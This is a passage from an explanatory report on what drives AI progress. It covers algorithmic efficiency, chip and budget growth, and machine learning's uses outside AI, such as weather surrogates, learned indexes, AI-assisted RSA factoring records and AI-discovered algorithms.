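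A shortage of compute might also prevent researchers from discovering good methods. The MIT researchers point out that a method could look useless or even harmful in a small test and become valuable only in a large run. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post for Epoch AI, a University of Chicago team argues that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A commenter discussing the post on the forum LessWrong calls this false, saying that researchers first developed the three largest advances on the team's list at tiny scale.

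The MIT results partly support the commenter. The modern Transformer already had a 7.9x advantage over the LSTM at about 10^15 FLOPs, and the researchers found the difference in exponents with eight graphics processors and three days of final experiments. For this advance, at least, a small laboratory could have seen that it worked and that it would work better at scale. A method that does worse in small runs would be harder to find, though comparing runs at several small sizes could still show that it was catching up.

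### Comparing with last year's methods

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that scale dependence inflates estimates of progress but thinks the effect is small inside AI companies. The distortion comes from the growth in compute between the old method and the new measurement. A comparison with an LSTM includes many years of that growth, while a company's comparison of its new model with last year's methods includes only one.

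Davidson illustrates this with made-up numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOPs in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOPs to match the newer model, so the company reports a gain of 3.3x. To remove the effect of growing compute, it should also train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOPs. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOPs to match that smaller model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5x, so the company's first figure was slightly too high.

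The measured exponents support this. Between the Retro Transformer and the modern one, the exponent rose only from 0.089 to 0.093, so tripling the compute would increase the gain by 5%. But the gain in this comparison was also small, at only 1.33x for all four changes. Using a recent baseline fixes the distortion but doesn't guarantee that much progress will be left.

Davidson is also guessing about how companies measure their progress, and calls on them to publish the necessary data. Even if the guess is right, it doesn't strengthen the 22,000x estimate, which compares methods that are many years apart.

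### If computers stopped growing

If chips stopped improving and developers stopped buying more of them, training runs would stay at their present size. The 63% yearly gain over LSTMs would then stop at once, because it came entirely from larger runs. Existing models would keep their efficiency, but improving on them would take new methods or better data.

Two estimates, both from small training runs, suggest how fast that might happen. Forethought uses the first version of the MIT study, which extended its estimates to 2025. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 with growing compute, but about every 13 months with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOPs. Patel and Han's 44x efficiency gain in six years, also at fixed compute, works out to a doubling about every 13 months as well.

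That is still faster than Moore's law, but it may not be possible to repeat either gain. In the first estimate, almost all of the progress came from the switch to Transformers, and the rate would be far slower without it. In the second, about two-thirds of the doublings came from better data. The researchers also had increasingly powerful computers for their experiments, and in this scenario that growth would stop.

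Davidson thinks the slowdown would be mild, because companies already observe rates of progress close to those they would see at fixed compute. If researchers have favoured large-scale methods only because their computers were growing, progress might slow sharply and then recover as they learned to get more from runs of a fixed size. Nobody knows how long the recovery would take. Forethought adds that the level at which compute stops growing also matters. Few people have been able to experiment with today's largest runs, so there may be many undiscovered methods that work only at that size.

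A halt would ease one pressure on data, since a training run of fixed size doesn't need more text every year. The text would still have to get better, though, and if the gains from filtering do fade in large runs, filtering may already be helping the leading developers less than Patel and Han's figures suggest.

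## How much of AI's growth came from better chips, more spending and better learning?

Better chips probably contributed less to AI's recent growth than larger budgets or better learning did. It is unclear which of those two contributed more, because estimates of how fast learning has become more efficient still vary widely.

### Dividing up the growth

Training compute, one of the two factors in effective compute, is itself the money spent multiplied by price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar of hardware buys. Growth in effective compute is therefore the product of three yearly rates:

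growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance × growth in algorithmic efficiency

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, put these factors at roughly 2.5x, 1.5x and 3x a year. Multiplied together, they come to 11.25x, which the researchers round down to 10x.

When factors multiply, the credit each one gets can depend on which we count first. Suppose spending quadruples and chips' price-performance doubles, so that a developer gets 8 units of compute instead of 1. If we count the better chips first, they raise the total from 1 to 2, and spending adds the other 6 units. If we count spending first, it raises the total from 1 to 4, and the chips add the other 4. Logarithms avoid this problem because they turn the product into a sum. Quadrupling is two doublings and doubling is one, so spending accounts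 for two-thirds of the growth in either order.

For a more realistic example, suppose training compute grows 4.1x a year, close to the 4.17x that Epoch AI estimated for leading models since 2018. Chips that improve at the pace of Moore's law contribute a factor of 1.41. The remaining factor of 2.9 (4.1/1.41) has to come from larger budgets, which pay for more chips and longer training runs. For algorithmic efficiency, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives 2.1x a year, compared with 2.8x for the older estimate it revises. With the lower figure, learning's share of the growth is

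ln(2.1) / (ln(4.1) + ln(2.1)) = 34%

With the higher figure it is 42%. Budgets then account for 44 to 50% and chips for only 14 to 16%.

Epoch AI also divided the growth in training compute into physical causes. Each year, chips became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips contributed about a quarter of the growth, more chips two-fifths and longer runs a third. The three factors multiply to 3.6, less than the overall growth, because some models lack data on one or more of them. Faster chips don't always make computation cheaper, because a chip that runs twice as fast but costs twice as much has the same price-performance.

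### The newest figures

Recent estimates of growth are somewhat higher. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train the most advanced language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5x a year. The performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. Although the periods differ, multiplying the growth in costs by the growth in performance per dollar gives 5.2x a year, close to the estimated growth in compute.

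If training compute grows 5x and chips contribute 1.49x, larger budgets contribute about 3.4x. The last three rows of this table combine those figures with different estimates of efficiency:

| Growth in training compute | Growth in efficiency | Share from chips | Share from budgets | Share from learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1x | 2.1x | 16% | 50% | 34% |
| 4.1x | 2.8x | 14% | 44% | 42% |
| 3.75x (Genewein and colleagues) | 3x | 17% | 38% | 45% |
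| 5x | 2.5x (Tadepalli) | 16% | 48% | 36% |
| 5x | 6x (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| 5x | 10x (Epoch AI's best guess) | 10% | 31% | 59% |

Better learning contributed at least twice as much as better chips in every row of the table. It contributed more than higher spending only if efficiency grew faster than about 3.4x a year, and some estimates are above that rate while others are below it. In the highest estimate, learning's contribution also includes gains from better data.

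### Where the gains in AI chips came from

Even the modest share from chips is mostly not the result of finer transistors. Bill Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, has broken down the company's progress by cause. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, explained a 1,000-fold gain in ten years in how fast a single chip can run a trained model. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extended this to about 5,000-fold in twelve years:

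| Source of gain | 10 years to 2023 | 12 years to 2024 | Share of the 12-year gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-precision numbers | 16x | 32x | 41% |
| Specialised instructions | 12.5x | 12.5x | 30% |
| Finer transistors | 2.5x | 3x | 13% |
| Skipping zeros | 2x | 2x | 8% |
| Larger chips | – | 2x | 8% |

Lower precision means storing each number with fewer binary digits, or bits. Neural networks tolerate rounding well, so Nvidia could go from 32 bits per number to as few as 4. An 8-bit number has a quarter as many bits as a 32-bit one, but by Dally's figures, multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers takes only about a twelfth of the chip area and a fifteenth of the energy.

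Specialised instructions save energy by doing more arithmetic per instruction. A chip has to fetch and decode each instruction and fetch the numbers it applies to, and this overhead takes about 20 times as much energy as a single multiplication and addition. In 2017, Nvidia introduced circuits called Tensor Cores, which process whole blocks of numbers with one instruction. The first version did 64 multiplications and additions in each clock cycle. The overhead of such an instruction adds only about a fifth to the energy used for the arithmetic.

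Skipping zeros doubles a chip's speed only if at least two of every four numbers are zero. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two of the largest pieces of silicon that its manufacturer could produce, which raises performance but uses twice as much silicon. Finer transistors contributed only a factor of 3 in twelve years, while Moore's law alone would suggest 64. The factor of 3 probably understates their role, because denser chips also had more room for the specialised circuits.

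Dally's figures measure a chip's peak speed, regardless of price. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measures progress per dollar from 2007 to 2025, comparing chips' performance on numbers of the same length. With 16-bit numbers, performance per dollar rose by 40.8% a year, almost exactly the pace of Moore's law. The researchers criticise "Huang's law", a faster rate named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, because it mixes 16-bit results with results for shorter numbers, which nearly doubles the measured rate.

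Memory improved much more slowly. A GPU keeps most of its data on separate memory chips, and the speed per dollar at which it can move data to and from them rose by only 7.8% a year. The arithmetic circuits may therefore sit idle until data arrives. Since 2016, Nvidia has used high-bandwidth memory, which moves data much faster but is expensive. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, this memory now accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024.

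Peak arithmetic can also understate progress. A summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6x. The first measure accounts for memory and the links between chips.

Epoch AI estimates that price-performance is currently improving by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. It multiplied the number of operations by the bits in each number, so a chip doesn't score higher just for using shorter numbers. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. The estimate is a weak basis for a forecast because it covers only three years and includes one such jump. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the doubling time since the early 2010s at about 2.5 years, or 1.32x a year, which is slower than Moore's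 law.

The largest source of Dally's gains, using fewer bits per number, is also nearly used up. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit. Epoch AI thinks there is little or no room left for further reductions. If so, future improvements in chips will depend more on finer transistors, better memory and new designs.

### A warning from 2020

Some researchers worried about growing budgets well before spending reached its present scale. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) gathered 1,058 papers from five areas of AI to see how accuracy depended on compute. For image recognition on ImageNet, the compute required rose with about the ninth power of performance, so halving the error rate took about 500 (2^9) times as much compute. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent ran from 7 to 13.9.

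In theory, the exponent should be at least 4. By a standard statistical result, halving a model's error takes at least four times as many examples. If the network must also have more parameters than there are examples, it has to become at least four times as large too. Training compute grows with the product of the two, so it rises at least 16-fold, or 2^4. The gap between 4 and 9 suggested that methods could improve a lot.

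Thompson and colleagues also saw that the growth relied on using more chips, which was expensive. In 2012, AlexNet trained on two GPUs for five or six days. By 2019, a leading image network needed about 1,000 of Google's AI chips for six days. They estimated that cutting the ImageNet error rate to 5% would take another 100,000 times as much compute, even under the more optimistic of two formulas. They thought the cost would be prohibitive and that computational limits would "soon be constraining" for a range of applications.

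The paper's diagnosis has held up better than its timing. The compute used to train the most advanced language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, and developers have mostly paid for it with larger budgets, as the paper's argument implied. But the paper underestimated how much they would be willing to pay. The comparison is loose because most of that money went into language models, not into reducing errors on ImageNet.

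### Can budgets keep growing?

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated in May that investment in AI chips and data centres would approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world economic output. The largest cloud companies had been raising their investment by about 70% a year. By June, five of them were on course to invest more in the third quarter than their businesses generated in cash.

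In August, Epoch AI examined Anthropic's plans and judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to them. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Leading developers have also increased their computing power by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total grew about 3x in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20% of that total at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, developers that start with 20% of the total and grow a third faster than it reach about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the total. Growing 4x a year would then require investment to more than double every year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically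 speeds up economic growth.

Manufacturing capacity may limit the growth of AI computing before funding does. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor chips. The shortage was therefore mainly in memory and packaging, and manufacturers could make many more AI processors if supplies of both caught up. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is still growing 2.5x a year, down from about 6x in 2023.

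Electricity use grows roughly in line with spending. The most efficient AI chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year, but computation per dollar improves at about the same rate, so a million dollars' worth of chips still draws about the same amount of power. OpenAI's data centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion and takes about two years to build, so developers must commit the money long before they know how much compute they will need.

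Training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, but this source of growth is likely to end. Epoch AI expects runs to reach a limit of about nine months around 2027, because beyond that length a developer would do better to start later with improved chips and methods. Developers would then have to add chips even faster to keep training compute growing at the same pace.

### If budgets level off

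Suppose training budgets stop growing while price-performance keeps rising by 1.49x a year and algorithmic efficiency by 2.5x. Effective compute would then grow 3.7x a year instead of 12.5x. This is 1.9 doublings a year instead of 3.6, so growth would slow by almost half on a logarithmic scale. Better learning would become the main driver of progress, accounting for 70% of the remaining growth, but only because spending, the largest other source, had stopped growing.

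The slowdown might come gradually. A company that spends the same amount on chips every year still owns more of them each year, at least until the old ones wear out. Existing abilities would also keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms alone would cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

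### Why efficiency can raise demand

Better efficiency has increased the need for chips, even though the same result takes less compute. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the cost of computing is falling steeply, but usage is growing even faster, so total spending keeps rising. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

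When the price of a task falls, total spending on it depends on how much more people use it. If the price falls to a third, spending rises by two-thirds if people use it five times as much, but falls by a third if they use it only twice as much. So far, AI has been like the first case. Dally calculates that the efficiency of Nvidia's chips improved 1,250-fold in twelve years, while the compute needed to train a leading model rose about 10 million-fold.

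Competition gives developers more reason to spend efficiency savings on better models. A developer whose method becomes three times as efficient could train last year's model for a third of the price, but a rival might use the same saving to train a better one. Genewein and colleagues expect cheaper AI to lead both attackers and defenders in cybersecurity to use much more of it. Demand can also grow faster than chips improve for a while. The price of renting a GPU for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, although newer chips offered more computation per dollar.

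### When the factors affect one another

This accounting of AI's growth assumes that spending, chips and learning are independent, so each could grow at its usual rate even if the others stopped. One reason to doubt this is that greater efficiency raises demand, which attracts more spending.

More compute also improves learning, both because some methods work best at scale and because researchers need compute for experiments. One calculation by Tadepalli assumes that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending. Thompson and colleagues had already suggested in 2020 that algorithmic improvement might require more computing power.

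The division between chips and learning is also partly arbitrary. Dally counts lower-precision numbers as a hardware gain, but they were useful only because AI developers worked out how to train and run networks with them.

The shares could change considerably just because some efficiency gains depend on scale. Forethought estimates that efficiency grows 3.3x a year when compute grows and 1.9x when compute is fixed. If training compute grows 5x a year, learning accounts for 42% of total growth at the first rate, but only 23% would have happened without larger training runs. The difference, about a fifth of total growth, required both better methods and more compute, so logarithms can't divide the credit for it between the two.

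The forecast for flat budgets would then also be too optimistic. If efficiency rose 1.9x a year instead of 2.5x, effective compute would grow 2.8x a year instead of 3.7x.

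## Can machine learning speed up computing outside AI?

Machine learning can make some ordinary computing much faster, occasionally by a factor of a thousand or more. But most of the gains so far have been one-time speedups to a single kind of program. Unlike a faster chip, machine learning has to be applied to each program separately. It can replace a slow program with a trained model, take over one part of a program, or help write faster code.

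### When a trained model replaces a simulation

A learned surrogate is a trained model that approximates a slower conventional program, such as a physical simulation. An engineer can simulate the air flow around a wing by dividing the air into millions of small cells and repeatedly solving the equations of motion for each. Instead of simulating every new shape, the engineer can run the simulation for a few thousand wing shapes, train a network to predict the result from the shape, and use the network for the rest.

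Whether this saves anything depends on how often people use the surrogate. Let S be the cost of one simulation and M the cost of running the model once. Let D be the cost of the training data and T the cost of training. Answering n questions by simulation costs n·S, and answering them with the surrogate costs D + T + n·M. The two are equal when

n = (D + T) / (S − M)

Suppose a simulation costs $50 to run, and an engineer runs it 2,000 times to produce training data, for $100,000. Training the model costs another $5,000, and each run of the model costs one cent. Using the model instead of the simulation saves $49.99 each time, so the engineer recovers the $105,000 after about 2,100 uses.

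| Uses | Cost by simulation | Cost with the surrogate | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $50,000 | $105,010 | none |
| 10,000 | $500,000 | $105,100 | 4.8x |
| 1,000,000 | $50,000,000 | $115,000 | 435x |

The reduction in total computation can approach a factor of S/M, here 5,000, but only if the number of uses keeps growing. Most of the initial computation goes into producing training data, so a surrogate usually has to be used slightly more times than there are simulations in its training set before it saves any computation. It therefore doesn't help with a question that people ask only a few hundred times. It also doesn't help with payroll, because the conventional program already needs almost no computation.

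### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting suits surrogates well because forecasters run the same computationally intensive simulation several times a day. A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the laws of physics to calculate how it changes over small time steps. This can take hours on a supercomputer with hundreds of machines.

In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) trained Google DeepMind's GraphCast to forecast the weather using 39 years of past records. GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and then uses that prediction as input for the next step. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast, which takes less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips. GraphCast was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast, made by the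 European weather centre ECMWF, on 90% of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and time ahead.

Training took about four weeks on 32 chips, or 21,500 chip-hours. If a conventional forecast takes 300 machine-hours, and we count a machine and a chip as equal, then after about 72 forecasts the model has saved as much computing time as its training took. This estimate is rough, but even if it were several times too low, reaching that point would still take a matter of months. It also leaves out the resources used to produce the data, because ECMWF had already produced the records for other purposes.

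A single GraphCast forecast can't show how uncertain it is, so forecasters also want a set of slightly different forecasts, which multiplies the computation the conventional method needs. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) describes GenCast, a DeepMind model that produces each 15-day forecast in such a set in about eight minutes on one chip. GenCast beat ECMWF's set of forecasts on 97% of 1,320 targets. In 2025 Google announced a successor, WeatherNext 2, that was eight times as fast.

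Hurricanes are a harder test because the strongest winds occupy a small area and the worst storms are rare. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The meteorologist Michael Lowry compared the model with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to September 6 in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026). The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days ahead, and predicted their strength about as well. The path result is impressive because the official forecasters can see the model's output along with their other information.

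GraphCast takes less computing than the program it replaces and also forecasts better, which is more than people usually expect of a surrogate. It could do this because it was trained on records that ECMWF had made by combining a physical simulation with real measurements from satellites, balloons and ground stations, rather than on old forecasts. The network could therefore learn from the atmosphere as well as from the simulator.

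### What a surrogate can't learn

GraphCast still depends on conventional computing. A physical simulation filled the gaps between measurements in its training records, and each new forecast starts from an estimate of the current weather that ECMWF produces in a similar way. Surrogates for most other simulations depend on conventional computing more, because nobody has 39 years of dense measurements of, for example, the inside of a jet engine. All their training examples therefore come from the simulator, so the surrogate reproduces the simulator's errors.

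A surrogate can also fail on cases unlike those in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They removed every hurricane of Category 3 or above from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model from Nvidia. When they gave the retrained model the early stages of Category 5 storms, it consistently predicted weaker storms. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean, the model did much better there, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere. A physical simulation doesn't have this limitation in principle, because its equations also hold for storms that nobody has seen before.

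One remedy is to detect unfamiliar cases and send them back to the simulator. This works, but it limits the speedup. If a fraction f of the questions needs a real simulation, the average computing time per question is M + f·S, so the speedup cannot exceed 1/f. In the wing example, sending back 5% of shapes would reduce the maximum speedup from 5,000x to about 20x.

Published speed-ups also tend to overstate the advantage of surrogates. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) examined 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard numerical method at problems like the airflow one. In 60 of them, the comparison was with a weak baseline, such as an outdated solver or one running at needlessly high accuracy. The evidence from weather forecasting is more convincing because the comparison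 was with the best operational forecast in the world.

Most of the speedup for any one simulation comes from the initial switch to machine learning. Once a forecast takes a minute instead of hours, making it eight times faster helps the forecaster much less, and further progress has to come mainly from better accuracy. Engineers and scientists can use the method on other simulations, but each needs its own data, training and checks. It suits calculations that take a lot of computing, are run thousands of times on similar inputs, and can tolerate small errors.

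### Learned parts inside ordinary programs

A smaller step is to keep a conventional program and let a model take over one part. The best-known attempt is *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (2018) by Kraska, Beutel and colleagues. It uses a model as the index of a database, which finds a record's position from its key, such as a customer number. Karpathy cited its neural network as an early success.

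Databases usually find records with a B-tree, an index that narrows the search step by step. If each step halves the range, finding one of 100 million sorted keys takes 27 steps. Kraska and colleagues pointed out that an index is already a kind of model, because it takes a key and predicts a position. If the keys run from 1 to 100 million without gaps, the key is the position, so no search is needed. Real keys are less regular, but a small model can learn their overall pattern. If it predicts every position to within 100 places, the program has to search only about 200 places, which takes eight steps. The model's largest error on the stored keys is known, so this search never misses a record. Small errors limit the use of surrogates, but here the final search corrects them.

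In independent tests, Marcus, Kipf and colleagues (*Benchmarking Learned Indexes*, 2020) confirmed that learned indexes outperformed conventional ones when the data was held in memory and never changed. But new records shift the positions of old ones, so the model becomes outdated unless the index leaves room for changes or the model is retrained. The speed also came partly from assumptions about the data that other methods can use too. In *Hist-Tree* (2021), Crotty used the same assumptions to build an index without learning, and it beat the learned ones.

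The gains are smaller in complete systems. In *From WiscKey to Bourbon*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2020) added learned indexes to a storage system that never edits its data files after writing them, so the models can't go out of date. Lookups became 1.23 to 1.78 times as fast. Google engineers also tried a learned index in Bigtable, one of the company's main databases, and reported faster reads in *Learned Indexes for a Google-scale Disk-based Database* (Abu-Libdeh, Altınbüken and colleagues, 2020). Adoption has been slow outside such systems, and PostgreSQL and MySQL, two of the most widely used databases, still build B-trees by default.

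Amdahl's law explains part of the reluctance. If a database spends a fifth of its time on index lookups and a learned index makes them 1.7 times as fast, the whole database becomes only 1.09 times as fast. To get that speedup, its developers would have to maintain a component whose speed depends on the pattern in each customer's data.

Of the uses of machine learning outside AI, branch prediction inside the processor reaches the most programs. When a program comes to a branch, the processor guesses which way it will go and starts work early. A wrong guess wastes that work. *Dynamic Branch Prediction with Perceptrons* (Jiménez and Lin, 2001) proposed guessing with a tiny neural network that keeps learning while the program runs. On a standard set of programs, it made about 10% fewer wrong guesses than a common method of the time. AMD and other chipmakers later used designs of this kind, which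 speed up nearly every program without any work by the programmer, as Moore's law did. But only a small share of guesses were wrong to begin with, so there is little room for further gains of this kind.

### How much speed ordinary code leaves unused

A language model can also speed up a program by rewriting its code. The result is an ordinary program that gives the same answers, with no model to run or retrain.

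There is a lot of room for this. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, took a simple task, multiplying two tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, and improved the program in stages on one 18-core machine:

| Version | Time in seconds | Speed-up so far |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 25,552 | 1x |
| Java | 2,373 | 11x |
| C | 543 | 47x |
| C on all cores | 70 | 366x |
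| Splitting the tables into blocks that fit in fast memory | 3.8 | 6,727x |
| Processing several numbers per instruction | 1.1 | 23,224x |
| Choosing those instructions by hand | 0.41 | 62,806x |

A factor of 62,806 is about 16 doublings, or 32 years of Moore's law. Some of the steps require only small changes to the code. *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (Schardl, 2023) describes a similar exercise on another machine, where changing the order of three nested loops in the C program made it 6.5 times as fast. The arithmetic was the same, but the program now read numbers in the order they were stored in memory.

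Programmers leave this speed unused for good reasons. In the MIT lecture *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, Leiserson (2018) called performance "the currency of computing" because programmers can trade it for other things they want, such as clearer or more reliable code. While chips were improving quickly, programmers could easily give up some performance.

However, the example exaggerates the speedup available from better software. Few people multiply large tables in plain Python, because free libraries contain versions as fast as the final one. That version ran at about 40% of the machine's theoretical top speed, so further rewriting could have made this method at most 2.5 times as fast on that machine. Leiserson and colleagues expected gains from better software to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", and to shrink as people explored each task.

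AI changes which programs are worth rewriting, and the break-even formula for surrogates applies here too. A nightly report that uses ten cents of computing costs $36.50 a year, too little to justify a day of a programmer's time. If an AI agent could rewrite and test the program for $5 and save nine cents a night, the work would pay for itself in 56 nights. METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, found in its *June 2026 Progress Report* that AI agents inside AI companies were already finishing optimisation projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to verify. Speed is easy to measure, and the new program's answers can be checked against the old one's, so a large share of the world's software might be suitable for this kind of rewriting. But speeding up a ten-cent program saves at most ten cents a run, and nobody would notice the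 difference for much ordinary code.

### Savings in practice

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches automatically for faster programs, and it has found improvements even at a company that already employs many experts. Language models propose changes to a program, the system runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

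This is worth a lot of money to Google, and it helps every program that runs in those data centres. But it is a small gain compared with Moore's law, which delivered 0.7% about every week. AlphaEvolve also made an important routine in the training of Gemini, Google's language model, 23% faster, which shortened the training by 1%. Amdahl's law implies that the routine took up only about a twentieth of the training time. An optimiser can move on to other routines, but the gains will continue only while some of them still take a lot of time and have room to improve.

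Two factoring records in September 2026 show a larger gain on a single task. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring a key, which means finding the two large prime numbers multiplied to make it. Researchers measure progress on a public list of challenge numbers, and the record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number, and 16 days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit RSA-896.

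Both used the best known method, the general number field sieve, rather than a new algorithm. It searches for billions of useful relations between numbers, a stage called sieving, and then combines them by solving an enormous system of equations. Free software for this existed, but it ran mostly on ordinary processors. AI coding agents helped Lu move the most demanding parts to GPUs and tune them. Kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a Slovak summary of Lu's technical account, puts the whole job at about 4,900 GPU-days and $414,000, with sieving about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known result before it. Weis had Claude adapt the same kind of software. Eisele's *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026) reports that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, and Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports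 that it used idle GPUs.

AI's share of the credit is uncertain. A day after the first record, Hall reported in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that Lu had seemingly used no AI, though Lu's later account describes the agents' work. Part of the tenfold saving also came from the GPUs, which are a product of chip progress. At the pace of Moore's law, a tenfold gain takes about six and a half years, roughly the time since the previous record.

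The saving doesn't compound either. The work required by the general number field sieve still grows rapidly with the length of the number. By the standard formula for its running time, factoring a 2,048-bit key, a common size today, would take tens of billions of times as much work as factoring RSA-896. Moving the software to another type of chip can't make up for a difference that large. A better factoring method would help more, and AI may be starting to contribute to finding one. In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, had found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit keys.

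### New algorithms, and what they are worth in practice

Better algorithms have sometimes sped up computing more than decades of hardware progress did, and in October 2026 AI systems produced many new ones. *Open No More* (2026), a post on the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, recounts that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that settle 372 open problems. The AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, but that was still more progress in theoretical computer science than in the previous three decades.

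One of the results concerns the task that Leiserson and colleagues used, multiplying two tables of numbers. For n-by-n tables, the obvious method takes about n³ steps. Mathematicians have been lowering the exponent since 1969, and by 2024 it had reached 2.3713. OpenAI's method lowers it to 2.25. For 4,096-by-4,096 tables, going from 3 to 2.25 would cut the number of steps by a factor of 512 if everything else were equal. But the exponent ignores constant factors, which were so large in earlier record-setting methods that those methods would be faster only for tables too big for any computer.

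This line of progress may also be over. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that OpenAI then proved a matching limit: any method that uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. A method that works directly on the bits of the numbers might still do better.

The most surprising result was about 3-SAT, a central problem in the theory of computation. It is the problem that SAT solvers work on, with n true-or-false variables and conditions that each name three of them. A condition holds if at least one of its three variables has the required value. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. Decades of work had reduced this to about 1.307^n, or 2^(0.386n), which is far fewer steps, but the exponent still grows in proportion to n.

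The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, said that this can't be avoided: for some fixed number c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps. OpenAI's algorithm refutes it. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, its running time is

2^(O(n · log log n / √log n))

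The O stands for an unknown constant factor. The fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any positive c. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found a similar algorithm on October 16 with no human input, writing 14 million tokens in the process. Both companies had their proofs checked by computer.

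This changes a great deal for theorists, who had used the hypothesis to argue that many known algorithms were about as good as possible. For example, it implied that the obvious way to find k mutually connected points in a network of n points, which takes roughly n^k steps, was essentially optimal. That may still be true, but the argument for it no longer holds, so it makes sense to look for a faster method. Within a day, Rousseau (2026) used the new technique in *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^o(1)* to improve the best guaranteed running time for factoring without randomness. The general number field sieve was already faster in practice, although the analysis of its speed relies on unproven assumptions.

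For anyone with a 3-SAT problem to solve, nothing has changed. The fraction in the exponent shrinks extremely slowly. Setting the unknown constant to 1 and using logarithms to base 2 gives these values:

| Number of variables | New exponent, per variable | Best earlier exponent, per variable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.97 | 0.386 |
| 2^100 | 0.66 | 0.386 |
| 2^1,000 | 0.32 | 0.386 |
| 2^10,000 | 0.13 | 0.386 |

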